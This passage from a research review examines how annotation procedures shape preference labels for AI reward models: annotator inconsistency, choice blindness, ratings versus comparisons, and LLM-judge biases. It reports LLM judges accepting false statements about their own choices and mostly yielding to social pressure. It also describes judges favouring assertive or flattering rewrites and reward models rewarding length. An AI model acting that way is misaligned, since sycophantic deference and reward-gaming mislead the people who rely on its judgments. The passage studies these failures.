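A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme. But requests on the same theme often deserve different ratings. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected 150 that covered the whole range. An annotator who distinguishes an ordinary question about privacy from a request to invade someone's privacy gets a higher inconsistency score than one who rates both at 90.

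The correlation might also come from the limits of the scale. Two ratings that average more than 92.5 cannot be 15 points apart, because neither can exceed 100. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will therefore look consistent on a count of 15-point gaps, even if they are careless. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, which may be why so few people gave very different scores to the two Goldman Sachs requests.

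The ratio removes the simplest version of this problem. If someone rates everything between 90 and 100, random sets of their ratings also vary very little, so the ratio stays near 1. The limit can still have an effect when a strict annotator's ratings reach the top in some themes and not in others. Imagine two annotators who rank ten requests in the same order and make no errors. The stricter one adds 30 points to each of the other's ratings, up to the maximum of 100:

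| Annotator | Five requests on one theme | Five other requests | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 10, 10, 20 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100 | 30, 30, 40, 40, 50 | 0.21 |

The stricter annotator appears more consistent only because the upper limit of the scale reduced the gap between two ratings. Strictness alone can therefore produce a negative correlation, though the example does not show that it did so in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model gives some reason to suspect that it did. The ratio's variance between themes was more than four times its variance between annotators, so the ratio depends more on what people were rating than on who was rating it. Researchers could test this explanation by having people rate the same requests twice and checking whether lenient annotators still changed their ratings more, especially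 on requests rated near the middle of the scale.

Careless answers can also shift an average even when they are random, because random errors don't always cancel out on a scale with a minimum and a maximum. Someone who clicks at random averages about 50 on every request, which lowers the average rating of very harmful requests and raises that of harmless ones.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators also seems to have a smaller practical effect than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They say it flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported figure appears to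 add the two together, but a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators would see only the 17 changes.

Filtering would also shift average ratings by less than the 13 points Li and colleagues claim. The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because they deliberately chose many borderline requests.

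### Defending a choice one did not make

Annotators can also be mistaken about which response they chose. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Most people did not notice, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu (2026) made the same swap with AI responses in *Aligning to Illusions*.

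Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. After half of their choices, they saw a page with a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. For each participant, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out the mistake on 18 of the 200 swapped pages (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

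One participant, for example, compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% figure covers several kinds of behavior, as Wu found by tracing what each explanation referred to:

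| Content of the explanation | Number of swapped pages |
|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 |
| Fits the response the participant had really chosen | 69 |
| Fits the rejected response on the page | 42 |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

In 69 cases, people gave reasons for their real choice, as if they were answering from memory and had hardly read the page. They clearly adopted the rejected response in only 42 cases, or 21%. Others may have noticed something and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The pairs were probably also hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. It is easy to find something good to say about either of two similar answers.

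The experiment shows that some people will justify a choice they did not make. A developer therefore can't confirm a label by asking the annotator to explain it, at least if the annotator no longer sees both responses. But the experiment doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary, because Wu did not ask anyone to compare the same pair again, and lists repeated testing as future work. Someone might choose the Venus explanation every time and still forget, a minute later, which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had picked. In ordinary labeling, the dataset records the first click, which these swaps did not affect. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but that experiment measures how much damage bad labels do, not how often annotators produce them.

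A swap could still influence later labels. Wu cites experiments in which people who had received the wrong face favored it in later choices. If the same happened with AI responses, defending an answer would help create a preference for it, as the constructive view predicts. Testing this would require showing participants the pair again after the swap.

When LLM judges replace people, some accept a false statement about which response they chose. Wu had 15 language models compare 200 pairs of responses each and give reasons, then sent a follow-up message calmly stating that the model had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. This test was easier than the one people faced, because the model's earlier answer and both responses were still in the conversation. When the first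 answer was only a letter, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another version, the message correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models that Wu properly tested this way, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Many of the models were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so newer judges may behave differently. The result also measures deference more than instability, since the message gave the model new information to respond to. An LLM judge will usually return the same label to the same question when the randomness in its output is turned off, as it was in Wu's experiment. Changing the order of the responses or the wording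 of the question is therefore a more useful test of such a judge than repeating the question.

### Change over days and years

People can learn what they care about, so a label that changes between occasions is not always an error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's kidney decisions in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. About a third of the participants were steady in both their repeated answers and their fitted models, and over time they relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Another third were unsteady on both and kept changing how much weight they gave to many features.

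Relying more on one feature could be a sign of learning, much as Hoeffler and Ariely's students developed more stable preferences by making tradeoffs. It could also be a sign of fatigue, because attending to one feature is less work than weighing eight. A developer would want the latest labels if people were learning but the earlier ones if they were getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which is happening, and that researchers need to ask people why they changed. Wu's results suggest some caution about asking, since people's explanations do not always match their choices.

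The longest follow-up so far covers general wishes rather than individual labels. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants who had each written a short description in 2023 of how an AI system should behave. In the nearly two years between, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, so they had far more experience to draw on. When shown their old descriptions, 92.0% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Nearly half (46.8%) edited it, but most edits were small.

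This is encouraging for the latent-preference view, but agreeing with one's own words is an easy test. Wu's participants often went along with a response they had rejected when the page presented it as their choice. Writing a new description, or picking out the old one from several written by other people, would have been a harder test. Someone can also want honest, concise answers for years and still give inconsistent labels when comparing two answers. In the original PRISM study, the qualities people said mattered to them were only weakly related to the qualities they later gave as reasons for choosing a response.

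PRISM-X also measures consistency within a single sitting. After talking to four language models, participants both ranked them and rated the conversations from 0 to 100. The model they ranked first also had the highest rating in 68.8% of trials. Kirk and colleagues call this self-consistency and use it as a ceiling for how well simulated users could predict people's choices. Two years of experience can't explain the mismatches, since both answers concerned conversations that had just ended. But some mismatches may come from the switch between ranking and rating rather than from ordinary wavering.

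## Whether ratings and comparisons disagree by more than random error

People change some of their labels even when the format stays the same, so a single rating that contradicts a comparison is weak evidence that the format matters. Early evidence on AI responses seemed to show far more disagreement than this inconsistency could explain. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two, with the option of calling them equal. To compare the two formats, the researchers treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie.

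### Mostly ties

Each cell in this table shows a share of all 500 pairs:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same verdict in 40.6% of pairs (the three diagonal cells). In another 45.0%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%). But both formats produced a winner in just 41.5% of pairs, and they disagreed on 34% of those, which is a lot given that unrelated verdicts would disagree on about 50%.

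As in Wang and colleagues' data, a tie in one format and a winner in the other is only weak evidence of a reversal, because the rating scale is coarse. Bansal and colleagues' method of pooling ratings probably added to the ties. In a separate check of how well people agreed, they averaged three people's ratings and rounded to a whole number, and the many ties suggest that they did the same here. Suppose response A gets ratings of 5, 5 and 6, and response B gets 4, 5 and 5. The averages, 5.33 and 4.67, both round to 5, so the responses tie even though A was rated higher. About 80% of ratings were above 4, so most responses had only three possible scores.

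The comparison screen discouraged ties by labeling the tie button "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The raters had no such instruction and could not have followed one, because they saw one response at a time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the different rules about ties.

### A baseline that looks lower than it is

Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement among people who made comparisons. The gap between this and the 40.6% agreement between formats exaggerates the effect of format, because the two figures are scored differently. The 62.7% includes half credit for cases where only one side called the responses equal, while the 40.6% includes none. With half credit, agreement between formats rises to 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), slightly above the agreement within one format.

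The format may still have had an effect, because the two figures also compare different things. The 62.7% is how often one person agreed with the pooled verdict of three others, while the 63.1% is how often the pooled verdicts of two separate groups of three agreed. Pooling removes some random error, so two pools should agree more often than a pool and a single person.

A simple model without ties gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose each person picks the more popular response 71% of the time. A majority of three then agrees with a fourth person 63% of the time, but with another majority of three 68% of the time. On these assumptions, the format could account for about five percentage points of disagreement, far less than the headline 59%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because pairs differ in difficulty and the researchers did not report how often two pools of raters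 would have picked the same winner.

The two formats also used different workers, thirteen for ratings and thirteen for comparisons, so the study could not test whether a person's ratings contradicted their own comparisons. When the two groups disagreed, the cause could have been the format, random error or a real difference in taste. The researchers checked their result by drawing several different sets of three workers from the four who had labeled each item, and the disagreement rate barely changed. But any two of these sets share at least two workers, so the researchers could not have learned much from this check.

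A third format, reported in the appendix, makes it even harder to attribute the headline figure to the difference between choosing and rating. Annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the original ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, even though both formats used the same scale. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together, as Hsee and colleagues' work on joint evaluation would predict. But almost any two sets of labels for these responses might also have disagreed about as often. Collecting the original ratings a second time would have distinguished between these explanations.

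### Close pairs and one striking exception

Ratings and comparisons disagreed more often on close pairs. The two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats picked the same winner, and by 1.28 when they picked opposite winners. One person's rating of a response differed from the pooled rating of three other people by 1.08 points on average, so the typical gap between two responses was not much larger than the typical disagreement about a single response.

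An example from Bansal and colleagues shows how little it could take for ratings and comparisons to favor different responses. The task was writing a question about how often a historical event was likely to happen. Three raters gave response 1 scores of 6, 7 and 5, and three others gave response 2 scores of 7, 6 and 7. The rounded averages favor response 2 by 7 to 6, but the people who compared the responses preferred response 1 by two votes to one. If one rater had given response 2 one point less, the rounded averages would have tied.

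Another example is harder to explain as a close call. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, following a long list of rules. Response 1 got ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and response 2 got 2, 1 and 2. Yet two of the three people who compared them preferred response 2. The raters had checked response 2 against the rules and listed the ones it broke, such as the word limit. One person who compared the two liked that response 2 "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found response 1 boring by comparison.

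The constructive view predicts this kind of shift in weights, but not in this direction. Under the prominence effect, people comparing responses should focus on the most important attribute, which here was presumably following the instructions, but the people rating them did so instead. The example also differs from the paper's abstract, which says that people favor accuracy when comparing and density when rating. Here, people favored the denser response when comparing. One example with a two-to-one vote can't settle which pattern is more common.

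To show a systematic effect, researchers would need to find a feature that one format rewards more than the other. They cannot find one from the numbers in the table, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary names. Bansal and colleagues checked length and found no sign that either format favored longer responses. The winners and losers of human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated responses were not consistently longer than lower-rated ones. They did not run a similar check for accuracy or tone.

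### Labeling each pair twice in each format

A better experiment would have the same people label the same pairs four times, twice as comparisons and twice as ratings, with enough time in between to forget their earlier answers. Leave ties aside for now. Let p be the probability that a person picks response A in a comparison, and q the probability that the same person rates A higher. If the four answers are independent, then

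- two comparisons disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)
- two ratings disagree with probability 2q(1 − q)
- a comparison and a rating disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)². This excess is zero when the format makes no difference to the person's answers, however much the person wavers. Three imaginary annotators show how it works:

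| Picks A in comparisons (p) | Rates A higher (q) | Two comparisons disagree | Two ratings disagree | Comparison and rating disagree | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 48% | 44% | 4 points |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 68% | 36 points |

Only the annotator in the bottom row has a preference reversal. The one in the middle row favors A in both formats, but less reliably when rating. This could mean that rating is a noisier way to report the same preference. Formats do seem to differ in how noisy they are. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts who judged paintings agreed with one another more in comparisons than in ratings. An excess above zero therefore shows that the format matters, but to establish a reversal, researchers would also have to check whether people's usual favorite changed. That takes more than two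 answers per format when people waver a lot.

When ties are allowed, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two formats' probabilities for A, B and a tie. It also rises when one format merely produces more ties than the other. A finer rating scale would help with this, as would giving the same instructions about ties in both formats. Having people rate the responses both alone and side by side would separate the effect of the scale from the effect of seeing the other response.

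If everyone resembled the annotator in the middle row, an experiment with about 1,000 pairs and four labels each would usually be enough to detect the excess of four points. That is 4,000 labels, fewer than the 6,000 that Bansal and colleagues collected from people. The closest studies of AI responses in the previous section each have part of this design. The study of ChatGPT answers repeated the comparisons but collected no ratings, and PRISM-X collected a ranking and a rating from each person but repeated neither.

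The economists Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, ran an experiment of this kind with gambles, giving people risky choice problems on five occasions. They asked people to choose on three of these occasions and also collected buying and selling prices, which let them estimate the errors in each format. They concluded that a considerable fraction of the preference reversals came from errors in pricing, while errors in choosing played a minor role. They also ruled out scale compatibility as the only significant explanation.

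Their result partly supports the latent-preference view, since they attribute many apparent reversals to mistakes. But other reversals remain unexplained, and annotators rate responses rather than price them. If rating is a more familiar task than pricing, errors in ratings may be smaller.

A realistic analysis would also let the error rate vary from pair to pair, which Lichtenstein and Slovic's original test did not do. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, estimated a separate error rate for each choice from how often people reversed it when they saw it again. For AI responses, the estimated rate should be low when one response misunderstands the question and high when two good answers differ mainly in style.

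### LLM judges in both formats

LLM judges are easier to test than people because a researcher can repeat a question many times without the judge retaining its earlier answers. Developers also use LLM judges to produce training labels, so the format's effect on these judges matters even where it poorly predicts the effect on people.

Bansal and colleagues also collected labels from GPT-3.5 for 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed 58% of the time, close to the figure for people, but the ties had a different source. The instructions for comparisons allowed only two answers, "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed. All of the model's ties in comparisons, 47.1% of pairs, were therefore due to the order of the responses. Ratings and comparisons had opposite winners for 8.9% of pairs, or 38%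 of those where both had a winner.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an irrelevant feature affects one format more than the other. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then had another language model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. In one example, an assistant had wrongly calculated that 15 people got on a bus at the terminal. The assertive version begins, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus."

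The rewriting flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of ratings across four open models from 2024. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect. This difference between comparisons and ratings could matter a great deal for a reward model trained on such labels, because a language model can learn to sound certain much more easily than it can learn to give correct answers.

The researchers also built a set of 400 prompts with formatting rules that software could check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs." They compared a response that followed every rule with a rewritten version that still followed every rule, and told the judge to consider only the formatting. Since both versions complied fully, the correct verdict was a tie:

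| Judge | Ties in comparisons | Ties in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The judges could answer "tie" in the comparisons but rarely did.

### How much comes from coarse ratings

Ratings might look more robust than comparisons only because a seven-point scale is too coarse to show small effects. Suppose a judge's underlying score is 6.1 for the plain version of a response and 6.4 for the assertive one. The judge would rate both a 6 but pick the assertive version in a direct comparison. The assertive tone influences the judge equally in both formats, but rounding hides its effect in the ratings.

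Tripathi and colleagues could probably test this with data they already have. They calculated each rating as an average of the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Two different texts would almost never get the same average, so the high share of ties suggests that they rounded the averages before counting ties. The unrounded averages would show whether assertive responses gained a fraction of a point.

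Coarseness also makes flips in ratings rarer. If a response has to go from at least one point behind to at least one point ahead, its lead must change by at least two points on a seven-point scale. A comparison between two close responses can flip after a much smaller change. The experiment also had no control that reworded the losing response without making it more assertive, wordy or flattering. Some close comparisons would probably have flipped after any rewording.

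Another of their results is harder to explain by coarseness. The researchers had the two larger judges evaluate a response that followed all three formatting rules and one that broke some of them. Ratings and comparisons both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the rule-breaking response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while ratings stayed about as accurate.

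If breaking a rule lowers a response's score by one point and an assertive tone raises it by 0.3, the response that follows the rules is still 0.7 points ahead and should win in either format. For the assertive response to win the comparison, its tone has to count for more than the broken rule. If tone counted for that much in the ratings too, the assertive response would tend to be rated higher as well. The judges seem to have given tone more weight, relative to the rules, when they compared the responses. This is the study's best evidence of a change in weights like the one in the contingent weighting model, although it comes from two judges and one kind of task.

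Other work on LLM judges suggests that coarseness nonetheless accounts for a good part of the disagreement. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes conflicts between scores and comparisons to the information lost in whole-number scores. Using the judge's probabilities for every possible score significantly reduced the conflicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 had preferred in only 50.1% of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Ties counted as failures, so these low figures don't mean that the judges usually preferred the other response.

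That test also found random error in the ratings. When the researchers sampled ten ratings of the same response from the same judge, at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. This is a serious problem when most responses get nearly the same score, because a one-point change can then reverse the ranking.

### Fifty labels in each format

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) came closest to the design with repeated labels. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions. For each question, each model made 50 comparisons, with the answers in random order, and rated each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

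On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict, and these were concentrated in some questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini on ten, but each had eight questions on which more than a fifth of its comparisons went against the majority. The average ratings of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose produces winners where the ratings show little evidence of a difference in quality.

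A single rating varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.36 between two single ratings would mean little, but an average of 50 ratings is much more precise. If the judges had considered the answers equally good, random error alone would have produced an average gap of about 0.10. The observed gaps were about twice and nearly four times that size. The judges therefore seem to have distinguished between many of the answers when rating them, even though both answers scored above 9 on average, which left little room for a difference.

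Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan's conclusion also rests on a statistical test of whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 questions. If each model's answer were clearly better on half of the questions, the test would find no difference between the models. A more useful check would be to count the questions on which the answer with the higher average rating lost most of its comparisons. Fifty labels in each format are enough for this on all but the closest pairs, but the paper does not report the result.

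On ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried rewording the comparison instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. This rate is a useful benchmark for the effect of switching from comparisons to ratings. If the switch changed the verdict in a quarter of similar cases, it would have no more effect than rewording the instructions.

Reducing the randomness of the judges' output made their comparisons more stable. But even with the setting that should always return the most likely answer, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the majority.

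### Either format can miss an effect

Speech judges allow a further test because researchers can change one property of a recording and leave the rest alone. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did this with six judges that score or compare audio clips for quality. All five judges that made comparisons favored a clip over a quieter version of it, but only one judge's ratings rose significantly with volume.

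The table shows four of their results. A win rate of 50% means no preference, and ties count as half a win.

| Change to the clip | Judge | Effect on ratings | Win rate of the changed clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | SQ-LLM | none for any clip | 59.1% |
| One second of silence at each end | UniSRM | none for 86% of clips | 6.9% |
| Half a second of silence at each end | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 points higher | 51.2% |
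| Angry instead of neutral voice | UniSRM | 0.39 standard deviations lower | 53.5% |

The first two rows are consistent with ratings being too coarse to show an effect. UniSRM scores clips from 1 to 5. Adding a second of silence rarely changed the score, but the padded clip lost nearly every comparison. In the other two rows, the ratings changed but the comparisons showed no clear preference.

The judges may still have applied the same criteria in both formats, because comparisons can miss real differences. Gemini's comparisons of clips with added silence produced many ties. UniSRM's comparisons of emotional voices depended mostly on which clip came first. Averaging over both orders cancels that bias, but it also pushes the win rate toward 50% and can hide a real tendency to rank angry voices lower. Comparing two formats therefore requires knowing how well each can detect a difference, as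 well as how much random error it contains.

Huo and colleagues also found that ratings of individual clips barely predicted the comparisons. For pairs of clips with the same meaning, one worded more fully than the other, the correlation between ratings and comparisons was 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.10 for SQ-LLM. Random error and coarse scores both lower such correlations, so these figures would be more informative alongside the correlation between two rounds of ratings of the same clips.

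The human listeners in the study only made comparisons, so their results can't show whether people's ratings and comparisons conflict, but they help show which of the judges' preferences people share. Like the judges, the listeners favored louder clips, choosing them about 61% of the time. The judges chose the fuller wording 71% of the time, while the listeners chose it only 55% of the time, which could be chance.

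### What people say matters and what their ratings reward

People can also be asked directly what they value, and their answers can conflict with their labels too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies this in PRISM. Before talking to any model, participants scored how important it was to them that an AI system have qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. The paper compares the scores for seven of these qualities with the ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 of the participants gave to 29,347 responses.

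The researchers measured features of each response with software and compared responses to the same prompt, allowing for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen. The table shows how many points the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation:

| Feature of the response | Change in rating | Quality it was meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | none |
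| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 | helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | none |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | none |
| Absence of defects such as repetition | +1.58 | coherence |
| Words of caution | +0.05 | safety |

Length had the strongest link to the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Words of caution had almost no link to the ratings, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100. These are associations in existing data, so they don't show that people liked length for its own sake, and longer answers may contain more useful information.

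The central test was whether people who said a quality mattered more to them also gave it more weight. If they did, someone who put helpfulness far above the other qualities should have given more weight to a response's similarity to the prompt. On average across the seven qualities, the weight rose by only 0.09 points for each standard deviation of stated importance, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true increase could easily be zero.

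The software measures were crude, so this result doesn't establish that people don't know what they want, or that they had no priorities until the survey asked for them. The measure for factual content counted numbers and capitalized words, and that count had almost no relation to how factual the participants thought a response was. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had judged the same model's responses. With this measure, the figure rose to 0.93 points, and the margin of error clearly excluded zero. People who said they cared about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found creative.

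This link was specific to each quality. When the researchers mismatched the qualities, for instance by pairing a person's interest in one with the models' reputation for another, the average effect disappeared. The survey answers and the ratings therefore shared something that the software measures had missed, which gives the latent-preference view some support. The result isn't conclusive, because the models' reputations for the different qualities were very similar, and an average over many people contains less random error than a measure of one response.

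Some participants had asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, and these requests predicted the weight they gave length better than their general priorities did. Those who more often wanted shorter answers gave length less weight when rating, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Their relative priorities among the seven general qualities did not detectably predict that weight. To learn whether users like long answers, a developer should therefore ask them about length instead of inferring it from how much they value being informed.

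The weights also depended on the conversation. When people discussed controversial topics, length counted for more and refusals counted less against a response. This fits the constructive view, but a person with stable preferences could also want a fuller answer about abortion than about a recipe.

Individual weights were nearly impossible to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. This doesn't rule out stable preferences, because participants had a median of only six conversations each. The researchers' statistical model did find lasting differences between people, especially in how much they valued length. When the researchers simulated participants whose weights had a stable part of the size the model had estimated, the correlations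 between halves were between 0.01 and 0.04, about as low as those for the real participants.

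## Which effects of the procedure reach the reward model

A labeling procedure can change thousands of labels and still barely affect how a reward model ranks responses. The model's input is usually only the prompt and one response, and never includes the annotation screen, so the model can learn an effect of the procedure only if that text predicts it.

### What the text can predict

With enough labels and a flexible enough network, both training methods fit the average label, which is the mean rating or the share of votes. Influences unrelated to the text, such as the time of day or the side of the screen a response appears on, average out.

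In the example of the two sleep answers, the plan received 75% of the votes, which gave it a lead of 1.1. If annotators also favor whichever answer is on the left, enough to add 1.0 to its score, the plan wins 89% of comparisons when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. If software randomizes the sides, the plan wins 71% overall and the model learns a lead of 0.89. Randomizing turns the position effect into random error, which shrinks the gap between the two scores. The plan still scores higher, and no feature of the text gains or loses score because of the side the answer was on.

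Without randomization, the same effect can reach the reward model. If a newer language model's response always appears on the side annotators favor, and that model uses more headings, the reward model will learn to reward headings. This may have happened on a small scale in Wang and colleagues' data, where annotators preferred the second response slightly more often. They also rated the second response as more helpful in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first. This is consistent with stronger models having written more of the second responses, but annotators could see both responses while rating, so position could have affected the ratings too. If both explanations are partly right, the reward model rewards the stronger models' style slightly too much.

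Reward models that read both responses at once are an exception, because the order is part of their input. Wang and colleagues trained one to write a justification and then name the better response. Training it on each pair in both orders raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 86.8 to 88.1. They attribute the gain partly to less position bias. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle sensitive information, also uses rewards that compare two responses, and averages the scores from both orders. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it. The critique helps the model use the text, but contains no information about where the response appeared on an annotator's screen.

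Some effects depend on the prompt and apply equally to every response to it. For example, annotators who find tax questions tedious might rate all answers to them lower. This cancels out when they compare two answers to the same question, but it can distort a model trained on ratings. Suppose a 50-word recipe is rated 5.0 and a 100-word one 5.5, while a 150-word answer to a tax question is rated 3.0 and a 200-word one 3.5. The longer answer to each question is rated half a point higher. But in a regression on length alone, 50 extra words lower the predicted rating by 0.7 points, because the tax answers are both longer and rated lower than the recipes.

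A large network can identify a tax question and adjust for the effect of the annotators' boredom, so this error matters most when the model is simple or the data are scarce. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares regression on the ratings themselves with regression on the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Taking differences removes the bias from effects shared by all responses to a prompt, but for linear models it can also make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better.

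Other effects change how much a feature of the response influences the judgment, and these do reach the reward model. In the contingent weighting example, the annotator gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 when choosing and 0.5 when rating. Accuracy is a property of the response, so a model that can detect it will learn a different weight from each format. Tripathi and colleagues' judges rewarded an assertive tone more in comparisons than in ratings. A reward model could learn that difference too, because words like "indisputable" appear in the response.

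Length is even easier to detect. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues estimated weights from opening responses, including a large weight on length, and used them to predict later ratings. When participants rated two later responses from the same language model, the weights predicted the higher-rated one 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding information about the individual participant improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's ratings improved them by 1.11 points. This suggests that a reward model will mainly learn the weights people share, including any effect of the format on those weights. Participants may still have wanted different things, since they had too few conversations to reveal much about their individual tastes. Chen and colleagues had only ratings, so they could not measure how much of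 the weight on length came from the format.

Developers choose which labels go into the average when they process the data. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect, and to 0.878 after they also removed the pairs with no overall winner. Much of that increase is automatic, because they selected labels that agreed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the broader point that the score produced from pooled comparisons depends on how developers sample the comparisons, how they model the labels and which loss they use, so pooling does not recover a neutral human preference.

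### How selection enlarges a small difference

Developers use a reward model to search for responses with unusually high scores, as well as to judge random pairs. This search can turn a small difference in weights into a noticeable difference in behavior. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, which generates n responses from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

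Suppose a language model's responses vary in usefulness and length, that the two are unrelated, and that both follow a normal distribution. The average response has 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100. Measuring both qualities in standard deviations, let a reward model's score be

r = usefulness + w × length

where w is 0.2 if the developer trained it on ratings and 0.4 if the developer trained it on comparisons. The two reward models pick the same winner in 94% of random pairs, so someone who checked them on ordinary pairs might consider them interchangeable.

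When the reward model picks the best of n responses, the expected increase in length, in standard deviations, is

Eₙ × w / √(1 + w²)

Here Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

| Responses to choose from | Average length, w = 0.2 | Average length, w = 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 words | 300 words | 0 |
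| 4 | 320 words | 338 words | 18 |
| 16 | 335 words | 366 words | 31 |
| 64 | 346 words | 387 words | 41 |

Both reward models still do most of what the developer wanted. With 64 responses to choose from, the first raises usefulness by 2.30 standard deviations and the second by 2.18. The format hardly affects the usefulness of the chosen responses, but it nearly doubles their extra length. Reinforcement learning can go further than choosing among 64 responses, because it changes the language model and can make it write responses that would almost never have appeared among them.

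### Training on ratings or on comparisons

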